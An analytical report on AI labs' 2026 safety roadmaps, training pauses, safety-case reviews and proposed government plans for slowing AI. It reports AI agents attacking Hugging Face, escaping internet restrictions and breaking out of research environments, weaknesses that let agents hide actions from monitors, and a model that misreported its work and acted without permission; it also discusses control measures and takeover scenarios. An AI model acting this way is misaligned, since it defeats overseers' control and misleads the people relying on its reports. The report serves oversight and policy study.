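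Anthropic stopped the routine data checks because they found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. A later repeat also found nothing. Anthropic learned something from these results, but they are weak evidence that the data are sound. The goal covered only serious inconsistencies that Claude could detect, so the new checks might miss a subtle problem as easily as the existing reviews.

Anthropic gave no reason for doing less testing on misaligned models. This testing was the part of the goal most relevant to the missing technique, because it is meant to show whether the company's methods would reveal a badly aligned model if it had one. Anthropic had already said in February that its exercises so far were too limited to count as thorough. It could have kept this part of the goal and given it a new date.

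Anthropic withdrew the whole alignment goal while it considers which alignment goals are most effective, and it said it would publish more about its thinking. The only dated promise left is to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. Until July, the 90 days started with any relevant internal change to the document. The scaling policy still requires alignment assessments for the most capable models, but the roadmap no longer sets a deadline for any result in alignment research.

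Anthropic thinks it plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expected to have achieved most of its roadmap goals by then. But its largest security goal is not due until July 2027.

### Revision or slippage?

The four tests for slippage can be applied to the three most important retreats:

| Test | Promise to pause dropped | Isolated-network project postponed | Alignment goal retired |
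|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence named | Partly. Thresholds had proved ambiguous, but rivals' behaviour was a foreseeable problem. | No, the company changed its priorities. | Partly. It explained the end of the data checks but not the limited testing. |
| Old goal on record | Yes, in earlier versions of the policy | Yes, in the archive | Yes, in the archive |
| Independent decider | No. The board approved the change after consulting the Trust. | No | No |
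| Loosening harder than tightening | No | No | No |

Anthropic does well on the second test and badly on the last two. The closest it comes to making it harder to back away from its goals is its intention not to weaken them merely because it cannot meet them, but the company itself decides when that is the reason.

Some outside checks exist, but none reliably covers the roadmap. Anthropic must discuss changed and missed goals in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. The policy requires an outside review of these reports only if they cover extremely capable models and omit important information from the public version. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request such a review. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether they worked. For example, the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had updated its log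 properly without asking whether it should have kept the alignment goal.

California has required the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, but Anthropic meets that requirement with a separate document and describes its scaling policy as voluntary. Williams and Freund suggest that the company could at least promise minimum staffing or funding for its roadmap goals, which outsiders could check more easily than a judgement that it had broadly achieved them.

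### OpenAI's dates for automated research

OpenAI's most prominent target dates are now for capabilities. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goals of building an AI system that could work as a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 the company announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first goal. It defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

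OpenAI wrote this definition and made the measurements itself, so its claim has the same weakness as Anthropic's marks. But the first goal is a result with a date, and the second clearly follows from it.

OpenAI's 2023 plan was to solve the core alignment problems by July 2027, eight months before the date the company now gives for its automated researcher. Since closing the Superalignment team, it does not appear to have set an equally precise date for the alignment work that should make the automated researcher safe to use.

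This difference is defensible because OpenAI can measure how long a task its agents can complete, but there is no agreed measure of progress in alignment. A date for an unknown technique would be little more than a guess. The company could instead state what evidence it needs before an automated researcher may work without supervision.

### Other companies

Anthropic hoped its roadmap would encourage other developers to publish their own. In March 2026, 11 other companies had safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's original one. Williams and Freund, who assessed Anthropic's new policy that month, could only hope that these companies would add roadmaps too.

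Google DeepMind and Meta both have frameworks for what they will do if a model reaches a dangerous capability threshold. Google DeepMind's first version, published in May 2024, included one date. The company planned to have the framework in operation by early 2025. Neither company appears to publish a list of dated safety goals with a record of which ones it met, postponed or abandoned.

Anthropic's record is hard to judge because its log lists a postponed project and a retired alignment goal, while a company with no public goals never has to report such changes. If readers hold those entries against Anthropic but don't fault its rivals for publishing no goals, other companies will have a good reason not to start a log.

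## Have safety reviews stopped AI training and releases?

Safety reviews stopped AI training and releases several times in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped commercially important work, which AI developers had rarely done in public. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* describes the August slowdown at OpenAI as one of the first of its kind.

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The table lists the main stops that followed, each decided by the developer itself. Several concern reinforcement learning (RL), the phase of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

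| What stopped | Trigger | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research jobs that could run code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face attack | Different for each job |
| OpenAI's work on its Astra model that fell short of new security rules | Tests could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability | From 7 August until each job met the rules |
| OpenAI's RL training of models meant for release | The attack and the Astra tests | Two weeks |
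| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | The attack and the Astra tests | Until 28 August |
| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | An agent got past its internet restrictions | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | For good, in that version |
| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Probably break-ins by its own models during evaluations | Several weeks for the training environments |
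| Anthropic's training of new frontier models from scratch | No incident, according to the company | Six weeks |

### The August pauses

The restrictions on Astra followed an existing rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* that a model at the Critical threshold needs safeguards even during development. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, had reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra where that work did not meet stricter security requirements.

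OpenAI therefore acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had faced the same kind of doubt in February and cited it as a reason to drop its promise to pause.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a broader slowdown that followed. The company paused RL training of its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. It also held back its largest planned RL run and meanwhile trained on a smaller scale to see how the models behaved, check the safeguards, and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

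Outsiders could see what kind of evidence OpenAI wanted before ending the hold, but the August statement set no score or other standard that the evidence had to meet.

OpenAI says the new monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. If monitored use made up half of a company's total computing, monitoring would add about 10% to that total. OpenAI also reports "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security standards, but gives no figures. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI told The Register it would not pass the monitoring costs directly to customers.

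### The stop in September

On 20 September an agent in training got past its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically, but it continued. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

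Under OpenAI's August rules, staff in this kind of situation were supposed to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. The company had also begun introducing controls meant to ensure that no single compromised part could open a route to the internet. Yet about three weeks after the large run restarted, one configuration error opened such a route through a gap that OpenAI's August checks had evidently missed.

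OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and added blocks at two independent layers. It resumed training on 1 October, saying it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

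That is useful evidence, but the claim does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or routes on which the monitors would detect an agent too late.

On 22 October two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research (another AI safety organisation), described other weaknesses they had found during a trial review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

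In November the company introduced a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that this system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. In September, however, much of the delay came before that decision. The monitoring system can now order a stop itself in serious cases, which should help more than halting output faster once a decision is made.

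### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but abandoned it in late September. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by the blogger thezvi, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the new model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

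This is the clearest case of a planned test blocking a release. The company found the faults before customers had the model, and no outside incident forced it to act. It also faced strong competition at the time, because Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 5.5.

But a model that misreports its work is also a poor product. Sam Altman said much the same on television, describing the decision as part of the normal course of business. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, so customers still had a recent model to use. The case shows that OpenAI will cancel a release when there are both safety and commercial reasons to do so. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do with a popular, profitable model with a less visible fault.

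OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for more RL training. If a later version passes, reviewers will need to know whether the training removed the dishonesty or merely taught the model to do better on the test.

### Anthropic's pauses

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that Anthropic had also found evidence of its models breaking into real systems during evaluations. Anthropic said in a 31 August post that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

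Anthropic later delayed pretraining, the first phase of building a model, by six weeks for its new frontier models. It said the decision was independent of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. If so, the delay may have been the most deliberate stop of the year. But without a published standard for ending the delay, outsiders can't distinguish it from an ordinary schedule change.

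A company can evidently stop work for a few weeks without having made a general promise to pause, but that doesn't show that it would stop for a year.

### Did the gates work?

The developers lost time and money in a close race, which is evidence that their safety processes can override their schedules. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other companies were following comparable standards.

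However, only two of the eight stops in the table, the restrictions on Astra and the cancelled release, clearly took place at a planned gate. Three followed incidents, although the link is only probable for Anthropic's August pauses. Two of OpenAI's August stops resulted from both a planned gate and an incident, and Anthropic's pretraining delay is hard to classify. OpenAI says its August changes were not solely a response to the Hugging Face attack, which is plausible because the Astra tests would have required some of them anyway.

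A stop after an incident shows that somebody noticed the problem and was willing to act, but also that earlier checks had let it through. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. California is suing the company and alleges 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that allegation yet, but the number of organisations OpenAI informed is high enough to suggest that its earlier checks were weak.

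The number of stops is also weak evidence of how good the reviews are. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how many reviews ended in approval and how many of the approved runs later caused trouble.

OpenAI set the standard for each restart, collected the evidence and decided that it was good enough. The September incident shows the risk of this arrangement, because OpenAI had already made the same judgement in August.

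The pauses were also short compared with STUK's delay of Finland's nuclear waste repository, which lasted more than two and a half years. This is partly because engineers knew what to do: isolate computers, block network routes and add monitors. OpenAI has not yet had to pause until somebody invented a missing alignment technique. That would be the hardest test of a gate, and the pause could last for years.

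### OpenAI's new reviews

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier RL run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but the company calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

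The review would work as follows, according to the financial journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

1. The training team writes a case covering alignment, containment and monitoring.
2. Somebody else writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk.
3. The training team replies to the dissent.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
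5. If a new problem could invalidate the case, the company starts its plan for pausing every run that depends on it.

A run should also pause automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. The company was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them. By November it required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.

The veto makes it harder to approve a run than to block one. Under the older *Preparedness Framework*, by contrast, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's safety leaders, only makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can reject. But three vetoes provide much less protection than they seem to if all three reviewers trust the same flawed test. The reviewers also work for the same company and feel the same pressure to keep up with rivals.

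The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

The September guidelines cover only RL training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes what happens afterwards. A model passes through three stages and needs a safety review to advance from one to the next. The table also draws on a detailed summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

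| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour |
| Internal use | The internet, staff messages, source code and company systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | More safety tests and simulated attacks, a review of alerts from internal use, and outside testing of the most capable models |
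| Release | Customers' work | Alignment, classifiers and investigations of misuse | None, but monitoring continues |

OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions at each stage, but does not promise that the group will review every one. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions.

The first gate is probably the most important, because employees then start using the model outside its isolated environment. OpenAI acknowledges that this greatly changes the risk. It also says it isolates models during research because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. Once a model moves to internal use, the company has to rely on alignment more. Reviewers therefore need good evidence about whether the model is aligned, which the field does not yet know how to determine. Monitors and classifiers reduce the danger, but reviewers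 still need that evidence.

### Outside assessors

In September Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run.
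- Transluce will check the quality of the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't suppress a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

The access is still much narrower than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist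 yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, points out a more basic gap: none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Transluce might find that an alignment test is poor, for example, but its job doesn't include finding out whether managers approved a run despite a failed test. The September guidelines do give the board's safety committee access to the safety cases, and require that auditors have enough access to verify the arguments. An independent auditor with that access and permission to publish would fill much of the gap.

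### Objections to AI safety cases

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

Safety engineers have objected to how AI researchers carried out that idea. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that most of the AI work starts too late. Researchers finish a model, test it, and then argue that it is safe to release because they found nothing wrong. Makers of aircraft engines also test their engines, but they argue mainly that they reduced the danger through design decisions at every step. A case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision somebody has already made.

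Other critics doubt the method itself. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Bowen and colleagues objected that a developer can stop testing once it has one compelling case. Feakins and colleagues reply that engineers in established industries keep reassessing a system until they retire it.

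These replies defend safety cases as safety engineers intend them, but they don't show that an AI company under commercial pressure will write them that way. Greenblatt's worry remains reasonable when the team that wants to train a model also has to argue that training it is safe.

OpenAI's guidelines address some of the objections. They require a case before training continues, so reviewers can still change the training. For the dissent report, someone has to look for evidence against the case, and the rule about new problems means approval can lapse.

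The process still divides a model's life into parts, with a safety case for RL training and separate reviews for internal use and release. Feakins and colleagues warn against dividing it this way because early choices affect later risks. For example, a team might train a model in a way that makes its written reasoning harder to follow, which would weaken the monitoring that the next two stages depend on. They also want a safety case to cover the organisation, not just the model. In September the monitor noticed the agent within 15 minutes, but the staff then took more than two hours to stop it.

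## What staged plans exist for governments?

In 2026 AI companies decided when to stop and restart training. Three published proposals would give those decisions to governments, and each divides the work into stages. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a team of forecasters, has the United States and China slow AI development together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would begin with a halt. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) would build up regulation and international bodies gradually.

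The first two plans are mainly about *superintelligence*, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The plans differ most in when and how they expect researchers to learn to align such a system.

| | Plan A | Draft halt agreement | Belfield's institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of work | A deal, a jointly rising limit on capability, a long stop, then a handover to AI | Growing openness between governments, a halt, research, then superintelligence | Four institutions, each built in phases |
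| What ends the main stage | Great confidence that the AIs are aligned, perhaps around 2040 | A record of success in alignment research and agreement among experts, with no date | Usually nothing specific |
| Who may change the plan | The US and China together | A council that starts with the US and China | Each government for its own rules, and mainly the US for the joint project |
| When researchers find the missing technique | During the stop, with help from very capable AIs | During the halt, without building more capable AIs | In no particular phase |

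### Plan A

Plan A is a year-by-year story that runs to 2040. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, American leaders make only good decisions, while everyone else behaves plausibly, including by trying to cheat on the deal. Without the deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. The project doesn't expect governments to follow the plan. According to Timewell (2026), a Japanese company that summarised the plan for executives, the project gives it a 3–15% chance and considers an unrestrained race the most likely outcome.

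Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an unofficial account by a writer who contributed to the scenario, describes four main stages:

1. *The deal, in the late 2020s.* The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both can inspect.
2. *The rising ceiling, from the early 2030s.* Companies train more capable models, but only up to a limit that both governments raise at the same time.
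3. *The long stop, from the mid-2030s.* Companies stop at about the level of the most brilliant people. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment and other problems.
4. *The handover, around 2040.* Once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Human leaders continue to make ordinary policy.

The first stage depends on whether each side can check what the other is doing. The paper estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and Alexander thinks the technology for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to prepare. The second stage ends when AI reaches a certain level of ability.

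The end of the third stage is much less definite. Alexander says the stop would last about ten years, but the scenario's dates leave only about five. He does not describe a test that would show that the AIs are aligned. He hopes that, in the best case, researchers will replace today's systems with a more mathematical kind of AI that they can prove things about.

Even after the handover, the AIs would not have to build superintelligence at once, because aligning it is harder than aligning human-level systems. Alexander would give them until 2100 if they needed that long to be sure. He says the scenario moves faster only for the sake of the story.

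### Working with AIs that nobody fully trusts

Plan A puts the missing technique in the third stage, but companies have to build AIs at the level of human geniuses before anyone has it. Safety during the stop therefore depends mainly on *control*, which means preventing an AI from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned.

Data centres would have such slow connections to the outside world that copying a model over the network would take decades. Guards would search everyone entering or leaving for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything the models did and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers would also make some models misaligned on purpose and study their behaviour under strict confinement.

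OpenAI's agents broke out of its research environments during tests in September 2026, which suggests that confining AI systems will be hard. Plan A's data centres would be much more secure, but they would have to hold far more capable systems for years.

Confinement also can't guarantee that the AIs do honest research. A misaligned model could propose an alignment method with a hidden flaw, and people might not be clever enough to notice. Alexander proposes that researchers first use whatever reliable work they can get from the AIs to make them trustworthy enough for alignment research. They would hand most of that research to the AIs only after that, and it could take one researcher tens of billions of years to do the same work.

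Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubts that Plan A would succeed. In comments quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a post by the blogger thezvi, he calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he expects people working with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers. The right answer might be that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like current methods, and he thinks people would probably ignore that answer and continue. He still sees some value in trying the plan, because the attempt might produce evidence that persuades governments to stop completely.

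Richard Ngo, a researcher who helped to improve the scenario, finds it hard to tell which parts are goals and which are there to make the story realistic, though a published supplement separates the two. Ngo also suggested removing the dates because readers would concentrate on 2040 and miss the details. The blogger thezvi replies that critics would then have complained that the plan had no dates.

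Ngo's first point matters more for a roadmap. A government that adopted Plan A would need to know which dates it had promised to meet. Otherwise, nobody could later tell whether it had missed those dates or changed its account of the plan.

### Why Plan A does not stop for good

The scenario also includes a "Plan S", in which governments shut down the development of more capable AI. The authors of Plan A take it seriously and accept that it might even be better than their own plan. They give three main reasons for not relying on an indefinite halt, and Alexander adds a fourth:

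- *Treaties collapse.* If governments wait for fifty years and the agreement fails, the race starts again, perhaps in worse conditions.
- *Somebody may cheat.* A country could hide the remaining 1.5% of chips and use them to build a dangerous AI. The authors estimate that this would take more than a decade.
- *Technology improves.* Better chips and methods could eventually let a small laboratory train what now needs an enormous data centre, and inspectors could not watch every small laboratory.
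- *Other dangers continue.* A long delay leaves the world exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which safe AI might help to prevent.

The nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia are the paper's main example of collapse. The last of them, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It expired on 5 February 2026 (Geneva Graduate Institute, 2026), three years after Russia suspended its participation during the war in Ukraine.

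But some treaties last longer, such as the Montreal Protocol, which is almost 40 years old. The chemical companies had an equally profitable substitute to sell, however, and companies forbidden to build more capable AI would not, so the nuclear treaties are probably the better comparison.

Whether Plan A is the better choice depends heavily on the treaty's stability. Suppose alignment takes 10 years with help from very capable AIs and 30 years without it. If the treaty has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting 10 years (0.95¹⁰) but only a 21% chance of lasting 30. Plan A is then better unless working with those AIs has more than a 64% chance of ending in disaster. If the yearly chance of collapse is 2%, the treaty has an 82% chance of lasting 10 years and a 55% chance of lasting 30. Plan A is then better only if the chance of disaster is below about 33%.

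These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats a collapse as equally bad under both plans. Tom Davidson, another critic, argues that a collapse would be worse under Plan A, because companies would build many more data centres during the slowdown and could quickly turn all that computing power to the race if the deal failed.

In the scenario, China and the United States would each build new data centres where the other could seize them, with China building in Canada and the United States in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each owner would destroy its own computers to keep the other side from taking them. A commentator quoted by thezvi doubts that Canadian voters would accept thousands of Chinese data centres on these terms.

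*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* mentions the simpler response of slowing AI mainly by limiting computing power. This would leave less computing power to redirect if the deal failed, and inspectors could enforce it more easily than a limit on new methods.

### Phases without dates

The authors also wrote a rough draft supplement about a less favourable situation, in which there is no treaty and a responsible company leads its rivals by 1 to 12 months. It defines four phases by what AI can do:

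| Phase | When it begins | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Already under way | It develops safety methods while AI is too weak to be a major danger by itself. |
| Mitigation and elicitation | AI makes the labour of AI research about three times as productive. | It guards against AIs that may be scheming and gets as much safety work from them as it can. |
| Pause | AI becomes capable enough to take over AI research and safety work, if it were also aligned. | It spends most of its lead on making the AI trustworthy. |
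| After the handover | The company gives the AI responsibility for managing further progress. | The AIs develop and align their successors. |

If AI reaches the third phase two years earlier than expected, the pause also starts two years earlier, and nobody has to revise the schedule.

The boundaries are hard to measure. The pause begins when an AI *could* do the work after more training and alignment, so testing what it does today isn't enough. The boundary also depends on which safety tasks matter most. If AIs are bad at work that is hard to check, such as developing a theory of alignment, they might speed up ordinary AI research enormously before they reach the boundary. Anthropic had similar trouble with its own threshold for AI research.

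The draft predicts that companies will handle this badly, probably continuing past the point where they should pause, and that people will gradually lose track of the work without ever deciding to hand it over. It says the most likely result of this plan is arguably that misaligned AI takes control. It presents the plan as the best use of a short lead, though it does not describe the plan as safe.

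### A halt first

Scher and colleagues at MIRI want governments to stop AI development before it reaches human level. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous. Once a dangerous system exists, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how companies train it, which would require much more intrusive inspections.

Their draft limits training by the total number of calculations, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP):

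| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without either |

The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, required. People could keep using existing models, but owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to a monitored facility.

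These limits would not work for long by themselves, because better methods reduce the computing needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in just over four years a model that now needs 10²⁴ FLOP would need only 10²², and anyone could train it without permission. The draft therefore also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect.

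Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Plan A also tries to slow the discovery of better methods, but requires companies to publish their research, partly so outsiders can object to dangerous work. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, lists "total research transparency" as his second principle, after buying time.

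If a company discovers a much more efficient way to train AI, publishing the method lets everyone use it, including people with hidden chips. Keeping it secret is also dangerous, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew the method, each could use it without telling the other.

### What would end the halt

The halt would continue until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting it:

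- Alignment researchers have a record, over several years, of solving problems in their field.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- Any further development takes place cautiously in a project that the whole world can monitor.

Governments might add other conditions, such as a plan for mass unemployment. The proposal leaves the details open, and the first two conditions need them most. It does not specify how many years of success are enough, which problems count, or whose agreement is necessary, so a government that wanted to resume could argue that the field had already done enough.

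Researchers could also build a good record by aligning every model permitted under the halt and still not know whether their methods would work on a far more capable one.

If Pachocki is right that a theory of generalization will probably need help from more powerful AI, the halt could last even longer, because it forbids building such AI. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level AIs may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones would be more likely to solve it but also more dangerous.

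The two plans disagree mainly about whether to rely on more capable AIs for alignment research. A halt may collapse before researchers solve alignment if they need such AIs to do it. But if the AIs would mislead them, Plan A may end with governments giving control to systems that only seem aligned. Neither side has evidence to settle this, because nobody has yet tried to get this kind of research from AIs as capable as the best human scientists.

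### Who could change the agreement

The draft agreement has more precise rules for revision than Plan A. An Executive Council, initially including the United States and China, could amend the text only by consensus. A technical body could change definitions and methods, including those for the training limits, unless the council vetoed the change. The technical body would also test permitted models to see whether the limits still prevent dangerous abilities. All member countries would attend a review conference every three years, though according to the proposal this interval may need to be shorter.

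The agreement has no end date, so the halt continues if nobody acts. Under the consensus rule, either the United States or China could also refuse to end it. These terms protect against slippage much better than a company policy that a board can rewrite.

A country could still leave after 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender its large groups of AI chips or make them permanently unusable. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the draft would allow other countries to take action against it, including cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Threatening a nuclear power with such strikes would be very dangerous. The authors also acknowledge that penalties did not stop North Korea from leaving a nuclear treaty and building weapons.

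Scher and colleagues know that governments are not ready to sign. They think a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. One by the United States and China without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years. An appendix therefore sketches six stages by which the two countries could build up to the full agreement:

1. They promise not to use AI for certain purposes, and begin tracking chips.
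2. They open secure lines of communication and warn each other before large training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them.
4. They put the agreement into force.
5. The world works on the problems that make superintelligence unsafe.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The paper calls this sequence hypothetical and does not recommend it as such. The sequence is most detailed on steps that people already know how to take, such as exchanging information and counting chips. The fifth stage contains the missing technique and has no date, which is appropriate because nobody can schedule that work. But it also has no intermediate results that governments could use to judge after ten years whether the research was succeeding.

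### Building institutions gradually

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, wrote his proposal in September 2024 and posted it in July 2025. He doesn't ask governments to accept a single great bargain. They would develop four institutions step by step, starting from rules and bodies that already existed:

| Institution | First phase | Last phase |
|---|---|---|
| National regulation | Companies assess the risks before a large training run. | Regulators decide whether companies may release risky models. |
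| International AI agency | National institutes test new models. | Inspectors try out visits to data centres. |
| Agreement on chips | Officials give each advanced chip an identity number and keep a register. | Chip controls support the agency's rules and monitoring. |
| Joint project of the US, its allies and companies | The partners agree on a pilot project. | The partners make agreements with rival countries. |

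Belfield models the agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Its first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, but it gradually gained stronger powers, and 178 of the 193 United Nations members now belong to it. Countries would have a reason to join the AI version, because those without approved regulation could not import advanced chips.

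A practical advantage of the gradual approach is that a chip register is useful even if nobody agrees on inspections, whereas a ban on large training runs does little if a major country stays outside it. Belfield also leaves agreements with rivals until the end of the joint project, while Plan A and the halt both need China's cooperation early.

But few of Belfield's phases have a clear end. The partners in the joint project would build a larger computing centre if they considered the pilot successful, but he does not say what would count as success. The US government would probably make that judgement, since he expects it to take the main decisions and consult the others.

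Early steps can also be undone. Belfield expected existing rules, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, to create pressure for stronger ones. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, six months before Belfield posted the paper. The plan doesn't provide for a review when a country abandons an earlier phase, though one reversal doesn't refute a plan that Belfield expects to take years or decades.

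Belfield's plan has no phase for the missing technique, although its first institution would need it. Belfield suggests that regulators might eventually have to approve each large training run, and that a run should not go ahead if they cannot be assured that the risk is low. If nobody knows how to provide that assurance for very capable systems, regulators would have to refuse every application. The gradual plan would then become a halt, and it lacks the rules for ending one that Scher and colleagues begin to provide.

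His plan also depends on advanced AI continuing to need enormous data centres. He acknowledges that the plan would be much less attractive if developers learned to train equally capable systems with far less computing power.

### The European Union's delayed duties

The European Union's AI Act is a staged plan. It entered into force in August 2024, but its parts apply on different dates. Bans on a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, began in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025.

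The longest list of duties is for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2026 EU lawmakers postponed these duties:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

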